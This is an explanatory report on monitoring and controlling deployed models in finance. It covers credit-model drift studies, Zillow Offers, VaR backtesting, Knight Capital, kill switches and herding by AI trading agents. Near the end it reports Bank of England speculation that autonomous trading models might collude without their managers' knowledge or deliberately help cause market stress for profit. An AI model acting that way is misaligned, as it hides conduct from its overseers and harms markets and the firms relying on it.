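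Recalibration works well when a recession raises every borrower's odds of default by the same factor, but it does little for the lender's bad slice. To raise the total forecast from 4,000 to 4,200 defaults, a constant shift multiplies everyone's odds by about 1.05. The forecast for the slice rises from 5 to 5.25 percent, or 105 defaults, but the actual number is 300. The total is now correct, but the forecast is still 195 defaults too low for the slice and 195 too high for the other borrowers.

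Label delay can also make a correction arrive after the problem has passed. Suppose a model forecasts a 4 percent default rate, which is right every year except 2025, when the rate is 8 percent. The lender knows all the outcomes of its 2025 loans at the end of 2026 and recalibrates the model to forecast 8 percent for 2027, which is four points too high. The forecasts are then wrong in both 2025 and 2027, whereas without the correction they would have been wrong only in 2025.

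Shoeibi and colleagues propose a way to choose between the two repairs. They train a new model on recent loans and compare it with the old one on other recent loans. If the new model ranks borrowers much better, the link between features and default has probably changed. They also measure how much of the calibration error a constant shift would remove, and how much each feature's own association with default has changed.

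| Finding | Suggested response |
|---|---|
| Ranking stable, little gain from a new model, stable features | Routine monitoring |
| Poor calibration, mostly repaired by a constant shift | Test a recalibration before considering retraining |
| Ranking stable, but a large gain from a new model or unstable features | Recalibrate and investigate |
| Poor calibration even after the shift, and a large gain from a new model | Retrain or escalate |

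They call a gain in AUROC small if it is below 0.02 and large if it is at least 0.05. On the 2016 LendingClub loans, new models beat the 2013 models by only 0.008 to 0.016, and the constant shift removed most of the calibration error. The second row of the table therefore fits best.

The constant shift in this experiment used the actual default rate of the 2016 loans, which a lender would not have known when granting them. The experiment therefore shows which kind of repair fits the error, but not how well a real recalibration would have worked. Shoeibi and colleagues also have not tested whether the suggested responses lead to better decisions.

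Their procedure can also miss smaller changes. To test its sensitivity, they altered the outcomes of some of the loans from 2016 according to a fixed rule. The procedure responded clearly only to the largest alteration, which changed 9.2 percent of the outcomes, and only with one of the three kinds of model. By comparison, the error in the lender's bad slice amounts to 200 defaults in 100,000 loans, or 0.2 percent.

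### Four policies on 1.35 million loans

*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) compares four ways to maintain a credit model, using 1.35 million LendingClub loans from 2007 to 2018, about 20 percent of which defaulted. Rahman and Tabassum initially trained the model, a set of boosted decision trees with ten input features, on loans granted before 2010, then evaluated it on each year from 2010 to 2018.

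The first policy did nothing after the initial training. The second recalibrated every year, using isotonic regression on the previous year's loans. The third retrained every year on the previous three years. The fourth acted only when a drift score rose. This score is the average of the mean Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of the numerical features and the mean Jensen–Shannon divergence, a comparable measure, of the categorical ones. The fourth policy used the following decision rule.

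| Drift score | Performance on the year's outcomes | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Any | None |
| Moderate | Calibration acceptable | None |
| Moderate | Calibration poor | Recalibrate |
| High | Calibration and ranking acceptable | Retrain |
| High | Calibration or ranking poor | Retrain, then recalibrate |

The boundaries between low, moderate and high were about 0.03 and 0.05. Rahman and Tabassum assumed that retraining costs 5 units and recalibration costs 1. The calibration error in the results below is the average gap between predicted and observed default rates, in percentage points.

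| Policy | Total cost | Average AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 0.608 | 3.5 |
| Yearly recalibration | 9 | 0.608 | 2.6 |
| Yearly retraining | 45 | 0.661 | 2.5 |
| Action after an alarm | 12 | 0.641 | 3.2 |

Responding only to alarms cost 73 percent less than yearly retraining, but the average AUROC was 0.020 lower. It kept about three fifths of yearly retraining's improvement in ranking over no action. It improved calibration only a little, and yearly recalibration improved it more for less money. A lender that uses its forecasts to set interest rates might care more about calibration than ranking.

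The alarm policy led to one retraining and two recalibrations, which should add up to 7 units. The total of 12 makes sense only if it includes the first training. Without the first training, the totals would be 7 units instead of 40, a saving of more than 80 percent.

Rahman and Tabassum also measured how stable performance was by adding the average yearly changes in AUROC and calibration error. The alarm policy had the lowest total, 0.029, compared with 0.031 for yearly retraining and 0.042 for yearly recalibration. They suggest that isotonic regression overreacted to noise in a single year's data. With only nine years, the differences are uncertain. The 95 percent intervals overlap, and the one for no action doesn't contain the measured value. The calculation drew years at random, which probably breaks up the sequence that the measure depends on.

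Several features of the test favour the alarm policy. Rahman and Tabassum set the drift thresholds between values observed in the same nine years, tried 69 combinations and picked one that did well, which a lender starting in 2010 could not have done. They also assumed that every loan's outcome was known at the end of the year it was granted. They acknowledge that real outcomes arrive later, which would delay all three active policies.

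The rule requires no action when the drift score is low, however bad the calibration is. If the couriers' pay cut led to defaults without changing the applications, the lender would see the defaults a year later and the rule would still require no action. Adding a line that requires action when performance is poor and drift is low would fix this.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit of retraining came from keeping up with change. LendingClub had granted only several thousand loans before 2010, so later models were also trained on far more loans. In the comparison by Shoeibi and colleagues, the old models had been trained on about 135,000 loans, and retraining helped much less.

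The assumed costs leave out the defaults that a less accurate model causes. If one retraining cost the lender as much as 100 unexpected defaults, the 33 units saved would equal the cost of 660 defaults over nine years, or 73 a year. The cheaper policy would then save money only if the less accurate model caused fewer than 73 extra defaults a year, which is less than 2 percent of the lender's total.

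### A drift alarm without worse ranking

A large change in an input does not necessarily make a credit model worse at ranking borrowers. In *CredWise*, Tiwari (2026) trained a model on LendingClub loans from 2007 to 2016 and compared later applications with the training data. The population stability index for credit utilisation, the share of available revolving credit that a borrower is using, was 0.10 in 2017 and 0.33 in 2018. By the usual thresholds, 0.33 is high enough to suggest rebuilding the model, but the AUROC barely changed, from 0.709 in 2017 to 0.711 in 2018.

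Tiwari warns that the drift figures alone do not show that the model had deteriorated or why the inputs had changed. The inputs may have changed because Tiwari kept only loans that borrowers had either fully repaid or defaulted on. That left 169,300 loans from 2017 but only 56,311 from 2018, probably because most 2018 borrowers were still repaying. Borrowers whose loans end early may use their credit differently from the rest, so the index could have risen even if LendingClub's applicants had stayed the same.

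The model's probabilities were less reliable than its ranking. In 2018 they differed from observed default rates by 5.9 percentage points on average. Their mean squared error was 0.127, compared with 0.133 for predicting the 2018 average default rate for every borrower. A lender could not have determined from the stability index alone whether to recalibrate or retrain the model.

### Zillow Offers

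A company that buys homes to resell also has to wait to find out how accurate its price predictions were. The American property website Zillow started such a business, Zillow Offers, in 2018. Zillow based its offer to each owner on its pricing system's estimate of what the home would sell for a few months later. In 2021 it began using its published estimate, the Zestimate, as the opening cash offer for some homes.

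In the spring of 2021, Zillow underestimated how fast house prices would rise, and the error earned it more per home than it had planned. Price growth then slowed. Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032, according to its results. In mid-October it stopped signing new purchase contracts for the rest of the year, blaming a shortage of capacity to renovate and resell homes. KeyBanc analysts examined 650 of its homes and found that Zillow had listed about two thirds of them for less than it had paid.

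Zillow announced on November 2, 2021 that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million for the third quarter because it had bought them for more than it now expected to sell them for. The segment that contained Zillow Offers lost $881 million before tax in 2021.

Rich Barton, Zillow's chief executive, said house prices had proved much harder to forecast than the company had expected. But the size of the loss also depended on how many homes Zillow bought. If 10,000 homes cost $400,000 each and each forecast is independently 5 percent too high or too low, the errors mostly cancel and the total is typically off by about $2 million. If every forecast is 5 percent too high, the loss is $200 million. A slowing market affects many homes at once, so the second case is closer to what happened.

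Zillow's managers also influenced the prices. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2021 that they had raised offers so that the company could buy homes faster, despite concerns among some employees. Opendoor, a rival, bought even more homes in the same quarter without a comparable write-down, which suggests that the market didn't cause all of Zillow's problems. But Opendoor took its own large write-down in 2022, when prices fell. Outsiders can't tell from the public record how much of Zillow's loss came from the model and how much came from decisions about how to use it.

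A company that buys homes using an unbiased model can still overpay, because owners choose which offers to accept. Suppose the model values half of all homes $20,000 too high and the other half $20,000 too low. If 60 percent of owners accept the high offers and 20 percent accept the low ones, three quarters of the homes bought are overvalued, and the company overpays by $10,000 on average. The company should therefore measure the model's error on the homes it buys. It can also compare purchase prices with asking prices and early bids, which are available before the final sale.

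### Credit forecasts in the pandemic

The pandemic changed the link between unemployment and default. In earlier recessions, a rise in unemployment had led to more defaults. When US unemployment rose from 3.5 percent in February 2020 to 14.7 percent in April, governments sent people money, and lenders let many borrowers postpone payments.

JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, had to reverse much of its 2020 forecast of credit losses. In 2020 it took a charge of $17.5 billion for expected credit losses, according to its annual accounts. But the loans it wrote off, net of recoveries, came to $5.3 billion that year and $2.9 billion in 2021. It released reserves in 2021 and recorded a net gain of $9.3 billion. These reserves combined model forecasts with managers' judgment, so the models were not responsible for the whole error. In a 2020 Bank of England survey, about 35 percent of banks reported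 that the pandemic had made their machine-learning models perform worse.

Payment holidays also weakened the early signs of trouble. A borrower with permission to skip a payment does not count as late, so a lender that relied on first missed payments would have seen fewer warnings just when many borrowers had lost their income. It could have counted requests for payment holidays instead, but it had no past data on how often such borrowers defaulted.

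### What US bank supervisors say

On April 17, 2026, the federal bank supervisors replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on model risk, with SR 26-2. The new guidance, published by the Federal Reserve, covers the two activities a lender needs after deploying a model. Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what happened. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as expected when products, clients or markets change. If performance moves outside the bank's own thresholds, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model.

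SR 26-2 leaves those thresholds to each bank and allows the method to depend on the available data. It sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law that result from poorly managed model risk. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the guidance defines "model" more narrowly than the 2011 version did. On the day SR 26-2 came out, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

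A footnote excludes generative AI, which produces content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because both are new and changing quickly. Under the footnote, banks should still decide what controls these systems need. The exclusion does not affect an ordinary credit model that forecasts default from a table of answers.

The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the agencies were right to stop applying rules written for statistical models to language models, but took a risk by not replacing them. It reports that the American Bankers Association welcomed the guidance for giving banks room to innovate. It also predicts that examiners will keep asking how a bank tests these systems, so excluding language models from the guidance may give banks less freedom than it seems to. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative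 AI isn't a license for inaction*, similarly argues that banks still have to deal with the risks, even if the technology is moving too fast for definitive guidance.

Others disagree about whether new rules are needed. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools they can use. According to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026), state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state bank regulators, who supervise about 79 percent of US banks, have published questions and risk levels that their examiners may use.

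The federal agencies said in April that they would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including the excluded kinds. As of July, that request was still planned, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). On November 4, the OCC filled part of the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title is the US administration's current term for AI. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems and mentions credit decisions among their uses. It suggests judging a system by the consequences of a failure instead of its technical sophistication. For example, the OCC notes that a simple program authorized to start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts.

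The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), says the framework creates no new requirements for banks. It also says monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. A bank that follows this suggestion would have to look for failure regions.

The boundary between the two documents can separate models used in the same loan decision. Suppose a lender uses a language model to turn free-text answers into a risk score, then feeds that score into its credit model. SR 26-2 applies to the credit model but not to the language model. If defaults exceed the forecast a year later, either model may be the cause. The lender can find out which only if it has kept the text, the score and the final forecast for each application.

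## Monitoring trading and market-risk models

A firm that trades shares or bonds can measure its models' errors directly within a day, and often within seconds, because new prices arrive all the time, whereas a lender waits months to learn whether its default forecasts were right. But prices vary so much by chance that even fast outcomes may provide little evidence about a model's accuracy. Prices also depend partly on what other firms' models are doing.

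### Fast outcomes can be weak evidence

Suppose a trading strategy earns 0.05 percent a day on average, and its daily returns have a standard deviation of 1 percent. Then it stops working, and the average falls to zero. Over n days, the standard error of the average return is 1/√n percent, so the drop of 0.05 percentage points reaches two standard errors only after 1,600 trading days, or more than six years.

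The firm can learn faster by checking individual forecasts. If a model predicts whether a share price will rise or fall over the next ten seconds and is right 51 percent of the time, about 10,000 independent forecasts are enough to distinguish its accuracy from chance at two standard errors. A fast-trading model can make that many in a day. But forecasts for similar shares at the same moment tend to be right or wrong together, so the firm will need more than 10,000. It also has to keep watching profits, because a model that is right 51 percent of the time can still lose money if it is wrong about the largest price moves.

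### Value at risk and its backtest

Market-risk models forecast how much a firm could lose instead of which way prices will move. The usual measure is value at risk (VaR). Suppose the lender keeps its spare cash in bonds. If L is the loss on those bonds over the next trading day, the 99 percent one-day VaR is the amount for which

P(L > VaR) = 0.01.

A VaR of $2 million means that, according to the model, the bonds have a 1 percent chance of losing more than $2 million in a day. If the model is right, losses will exceed the VaR on about 2.5 of the 250 trading days in a year. The backtest counts these days, which are called exceptions.

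The VaR backtest uses only the daily forecast and the actual loss, so a bank can run it on a neural network without looking inside. The same test works on the many VaR models that are not machine-learned, such as historical simulation, a common method that applies each of the last 500 days' price changes to today's portfolio and takes roughly the fifth-largest loss. The backtest is an example of what the US guidance SR 26-2 calls outcomes analysis.

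US banks count exceptions using a hypothetical profit or loss that leaves out trades made after the forecast, so traders' later decisions don't affect the test of the model. A bank can therefore have an exception on a day when its new trades earned enough to cover the loss (Federal Reserve, 2021).

If each day has the same chance p of an exception, independently of other days, the probability of exactly k exceptions in 250 days is

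C(250, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, divides the possible counts into three zones. Up to four exceptions are green, five to nine are yellow, and ten or more are red. The table shows how often a model would land in each.

| Chance of an exception each day | Expected exceptions | Green | Yellow | Red |
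|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct model) | 2.5 | 89% | 11% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 5 | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 4% | 10 | 3% | 43% | 54% |

A correct model leaves the green zone in about 11 percent of years, while a model that produces exceptions at twice the intended rate stays in it about 44 percent of the time. Moving the boundary would reduce one kind of error and increase the other, so the Basel Committee rejected a single threshold, according to *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones*, the version of the Basel text published by the Saudi central bank (SAMA). A red result, by contrast, "almost certainly indicates a problem" with the model, according to the Basel rules published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS).

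More data would help. Over four years, a threshold of 16 exceptions would falsely flag about 5 percent of correct models and miss about 15 percent of models that produce exceptions at twice the expected rate. But in four years a bank will have changed its portfolio and probably its model.

The number of exceptions affects how much capital the bank must hold against trading losses. The current BIS table, which labels the yellow zone amber, sets a multiplier of 1.50 for up to four exceptions, 1.70 for five and 2.00 for ten or more. Banks now calculate this capital from expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5 percent of days, but still use VaR for the backtest.

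Counting exceptions ignores their size and timing. A loss of $2.1 million and one of $20 million count the same. Suppose daily price moves are normally distributed and suddenly double in size, while the VaR stays the same. The chance of an exception rises from 1 to 12 percent a day, and a single month produces as many exceptions as a normal year. A CUSUM would react to such a cluster sooner than a yearly count.

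A bank-wide count of exceptions can hide a single trading desk whose model performs badly, so the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* also covers backtests of individual desks. Under the Basel rules, a desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99 percent level must calculate capital with a standard formula instead of its own model.

### The exceptions of March 2020

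When the pandemic hit financial markets in March 2020, prices moved far more than in the calmer period before it. On March 30, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's bank supervisor, reported an elevated number of VAR back-testing exceptions "across the industry" (*Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach*, Bank of England, 2020).

These exceptions threatened to raise capital requirements just as banks were losing money. The Bank of England's *Temporary approach to VAR back-testing exceptions* (2020) gives the example of a bank that goes from four exceptions to ten. Under the rules of the time, its multiplier rises from 3 to 4 and its VaR-based requirement from 1,000 to 1,333. A bank that is short of capital may then sell assets, which pushes prices down further and can cause more exceptions at other banks. Supervisors call such a rule procyclical.

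Supervisors responded by softening the penalty. The PRA let banks subtract the amount that the new exceptions had added from a separate requirement for risks that their VaR models left out. In the example, that requirement falls from 400 to 67, so the total stays at 1,400.

The Federal Reserve and the OCC let certain banks keep the multiplier they had at the end of 2019, according to RegReport's *OCC bulletin provides Q&A on COVID impacts on market volatility* (2020). The regulators noted that finding the root cause of the exceptions might take more time. The European Central Bank lowered the part of the multiplier that it sets by judgement, to offset the rise in the part that depends on the number of exceptions. One aim was to let banks keep buying from and selling to their customers, according to Mondaq's *ECB Banking Supervision provides temporary relief for capital requirements for market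 risk*. The British relief ended on September 30, 2020, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA ends temporary approach to value at risk back testing exceptions* (2020).

The exceptions were evidence that the VaR forecasts had been too low, but weaker evidence that any particular bank had built a bad model. A sudden jump in volatility produces exceptions even in a model that will soon adjust. If 20 banks had correct models and their exceptions were independent, about two would leave the green zone in a typical year. Many exceptions across an industry within a few weeks point to a shared cause. To see that pattern, a bank would need other banks' counts, which a supervisor has.

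### August 2007

Models can also fail together because the firms using them trade with one another. In the second week of August 2007, many hedge funds that used computers to choose shares lost heavily, even though the overall US stock market rose that Tuesday and Wednesday.

Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, did not have the funds' own records, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind. Each day it buys shares that did worse than average the day before and bets against those that did better, on the theory that the gap will narrow. The amount it invests in share i is

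wᵢ = −(Rᵢ − R̄)/N,

where Rᵢ is the share's return the day before, R̄ is the average return and N is the number of shares. A negative amount is a bet that the price will fall.

The strategy's average daily return, before trading costs, shrank from 1.38 percent in 1995 to 0.13 percent in 2007, so a fund had to borrow more to keep its profits up. The last column of the table assumes leverage of 8 to 1, or $4 of shares and $4 of bets against shares for each dollar of capital.

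| Date | Return without leverage | Return at 8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, August 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday, August 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday, August 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday, August 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund or bank trading desk closed its positions quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere. Its sales lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and when it bought back shares it had sold short, it raised the prices of shares those funds had also shorted. Those funds lost money and cut their own positions, which pushed prices further in the same directions. Khandani and Lo call this a hypothesis because they inferred it from simulated returns and public data.

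In a simplified example, ten funds hold the same shares, and selling one fund's whole position lowers the price by 1 percent. Each fund owns $8 of shares for every dollar of capital and sells half of them if it loses 5 percent of its capital. If one fund sells everything, the other nine each lose 8 percent of their capital, so they all sell half their shares and the price falls by another 4.5 percent. A fund that had tested this rule on its own history, with nobody else selling, would have expected its sale to lower the price by only 0.5 percent.

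In August 2007, where the models failed depended on other firms' holdings, which no fund's model had as an input. Past crises were a poor guide, since the simulated strategy had come through August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt, without comparable losses. There were some indirect signs, such as the shrinking returns and Khandani and Lo's finding that the returns of different types of hedge fund were more closely correlated after 2000 than before. A fund could not have used either sign to predict when the selling would start.

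### Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of trading. A mistake in installing software caused the loss, and no learned model was involved. The case shows how quickly an automated system can lose money when nothing stops it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out the facts in its 2013 order against the firm.

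Knight had put new code on the servers that sent out its customers' orders but missed one of the eight. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on a different function. Knight had stopped using that function in 2003 but had never deleted it, so on the server without the new code, the flag switched it on again. The old function did not register when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders.

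Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks, totaling 397 million shares. That is about 100 shares per trade, so checking the size of each order would have revealed nothing unusual. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion in unwanted long positions and $3.15 billion in unwanted short positions.

The account where these positions built up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. At that morning's average pace, the account would have passed the limit in about a second.

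Knight's staff did not make up for the missing automatic stop. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails mentioning an error, but Knight had not designed these emails as alarms, and staff generally did not read them. After the trouble started, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Flagged orders then activated the old function on those servers too, and the losses grew.

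### Limits, stops and fallbacks

The simplest control is to check each order before it leaves the firm. A program can block an order for 100 times the usual amount, or at a price 10 percent above the last trade, whichever model produced it. This check catches a misplaced decimal point but lets through ordinary-looking orders based on a bad forecast. Firms also need limits on totals, such as the number of orders a minute, to catch a flood of small orders like Knight Capital's.

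A position limit caps losses without anyone having to predict how a model will fail. If a firm may hold at most $100 million of one bond and the bond's price falls by 5 percent, the firm loses at most $5 million. But a firm's limit applies only to its own holdings. Twenty firms can each stay within a $100 million limit and together own $2 billion of a bond that they will all want to sell on the same day.

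A loss limit needs no diagnosis either, since it reacts to the money lost, but it is prone to false alarms. If the strategy that earns 0.05 percent a day still works, and the firm stops it after a loss of 5 percent since the start of the year, chance alone will trigger the stop in about half of all years. A limit of 15 percent reduces this to about one year in eight, but a strategy that has failed can then lose three times as much before the firm stops it.

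Stopping can also lock in a temporary loss. In Khandani and Lo's simulation with 8-to-1 leverage, a fund that kept its positions from Tuesday to Friday would have lost about 7 percent of its capital, compared with about 16 percent if it had halved them on Thursday evening and 25 percent if it had closed them all. But nobody knew on Thursday that prices would recover on Friday, and a fund whose lenders were demanding repayment could not have waited.

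Reducing position sizes is often a sensible first step when it is unclear whether a trading model is still working. This reduces the next loss proportionally, and the firm still gets results from live trades that can help show whether the model has recovered. Stopping the model completely ends those results, although the firm can still record the trades the model would have made.

A kill switch cancels all open orders and blocks new ones. It suits a fault that nobody yet understands, because it works regardless of the cause. It leaves the firm's existing positions in place, so a firm that was halfway through offsetting one trade with another remains exposed to price moves. Some members of a group convened by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority also noted that a switch that shuts down one system can block essential payments across the financial system (Bank of England,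 *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026).

If the firm has to keep trading, it can switch to a simpler method. For example, a firm that normally lets a model choose when to sell could sell an equal amount every ten minutes instead. This usually costs more on an ordinary day, but staff can predict what the program will do next. The fallback must not depend on the data or code that may be at fault, and the firm needs to have tested it beforehand. Knight's engineers went back to older code in an emergency and made the problem worse.

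Human review works where there is time for it. A risk manager can read the news, ask a trader why a position has grown, and decide whether to restart a model, but can't inspect thousands of orders a second. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, expects review to get harder with AI agents. In *Agents of change* (2026), she argues that having a person approve everything the agents do is unlikely to be realistic.

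Controls that protect one firm can harm the market when many firms use them at once. On May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. According to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, many firms' automated systems paused when prices moved past preset limits, which gave staff time to assess the situation. But so many buyers and sellers had left the market that more than 20,000 trades went through at prices over 60 percent away from those of moments earlier.

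A pause for the whole market worked better that day. An automatic rule halted trading in the main stock-index future for five seconds, and its price began to recover soon afterwards. Nobody can trade at an absurd price while the exchange has stopped everyone. Breeden asks whether markets with AI agents will need similar market-wide stops.

### Correlated trading by AI systems

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee described how AI could cause a repeat of August 2007. Firms might come to rely on the same few models or data sets, take similar positions and sell together under stress. The Bank's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) adds, more speculatively, that autonomous models might learn that market stress is profitable and help to cause it, or might collude without their managers' knowledge.

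The same document gives reasons why AI could make markets safer. Better risk forecasts could make forced sales rarer, and investment managers' portfolios might become more varied if they can tailor them to each client. When the document was published, trading firms mostly developed their own models and ran their neural networks largely within fixed rules and under human supervision. The committee also noted that many markets have little good data, so a neural network may behave unexpectedly when volatility differs from the volatility in its training data.

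Members of the AI consortium noted that dependence on common infrastructure could cause correlated breakdowns even among different models. Other members asked whether any of this was new compared with ordinary algorithmic trading.

In April, the Bank told a parliamentary committee that it was working on simulations to find out when AI agents would herd, meaning all buy or sell together (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). In June, the Bank, Germany's Bundesbank and the BIS launched an experiment in which language models manage portfolios in an artificial market. *Project Logos* (BIS, 2026) describes plans to compare the models with managers that follow fixed rules, and to look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. The launch announcement contained no results.

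Other experiments suggest that the answer depends on how the agents are designed. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues compared agents that learn by trial and error with language models in games where each player's best choice depends on what the others do, and concluded that the type of AI strongly influences financial stability. Language models don't necessarily herd more than people. In laboratory versions of classic investment games, they relied mostly on their own information instead of following the crowd, but instructions to maximise profit could make them herd.

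Coordinated selling has already happened without any known role for AI. According to the July edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), hedge funds that had borrowed to buy British government bonds cut their positions after the conflict in the Middle East began in February 2026. This amplified the moves in bond yields, but the market kept working. The November edition (2026), based on information from market participants, describes a similar episode in French government bonds, with limited effects elsewhere. The Bank attributes these moves to borrowing and similar trading strategies.

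Herding by AI agents, by contrast, is still hypothetical. The July report found that trading firms used more autonomous forms of AI mainly for research, coding and surveillance, and not for fully autonomous trading. It warned that this could change if such systems begin to beat older models in tests. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, said in November that AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers.

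An October 2026 survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority indicates how much freedom financial firms of all kinds allow their agents. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 80 percent of the firms that answered the full survey used agents to support decisions that people controlled. About 46 percent had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22 percent had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy.
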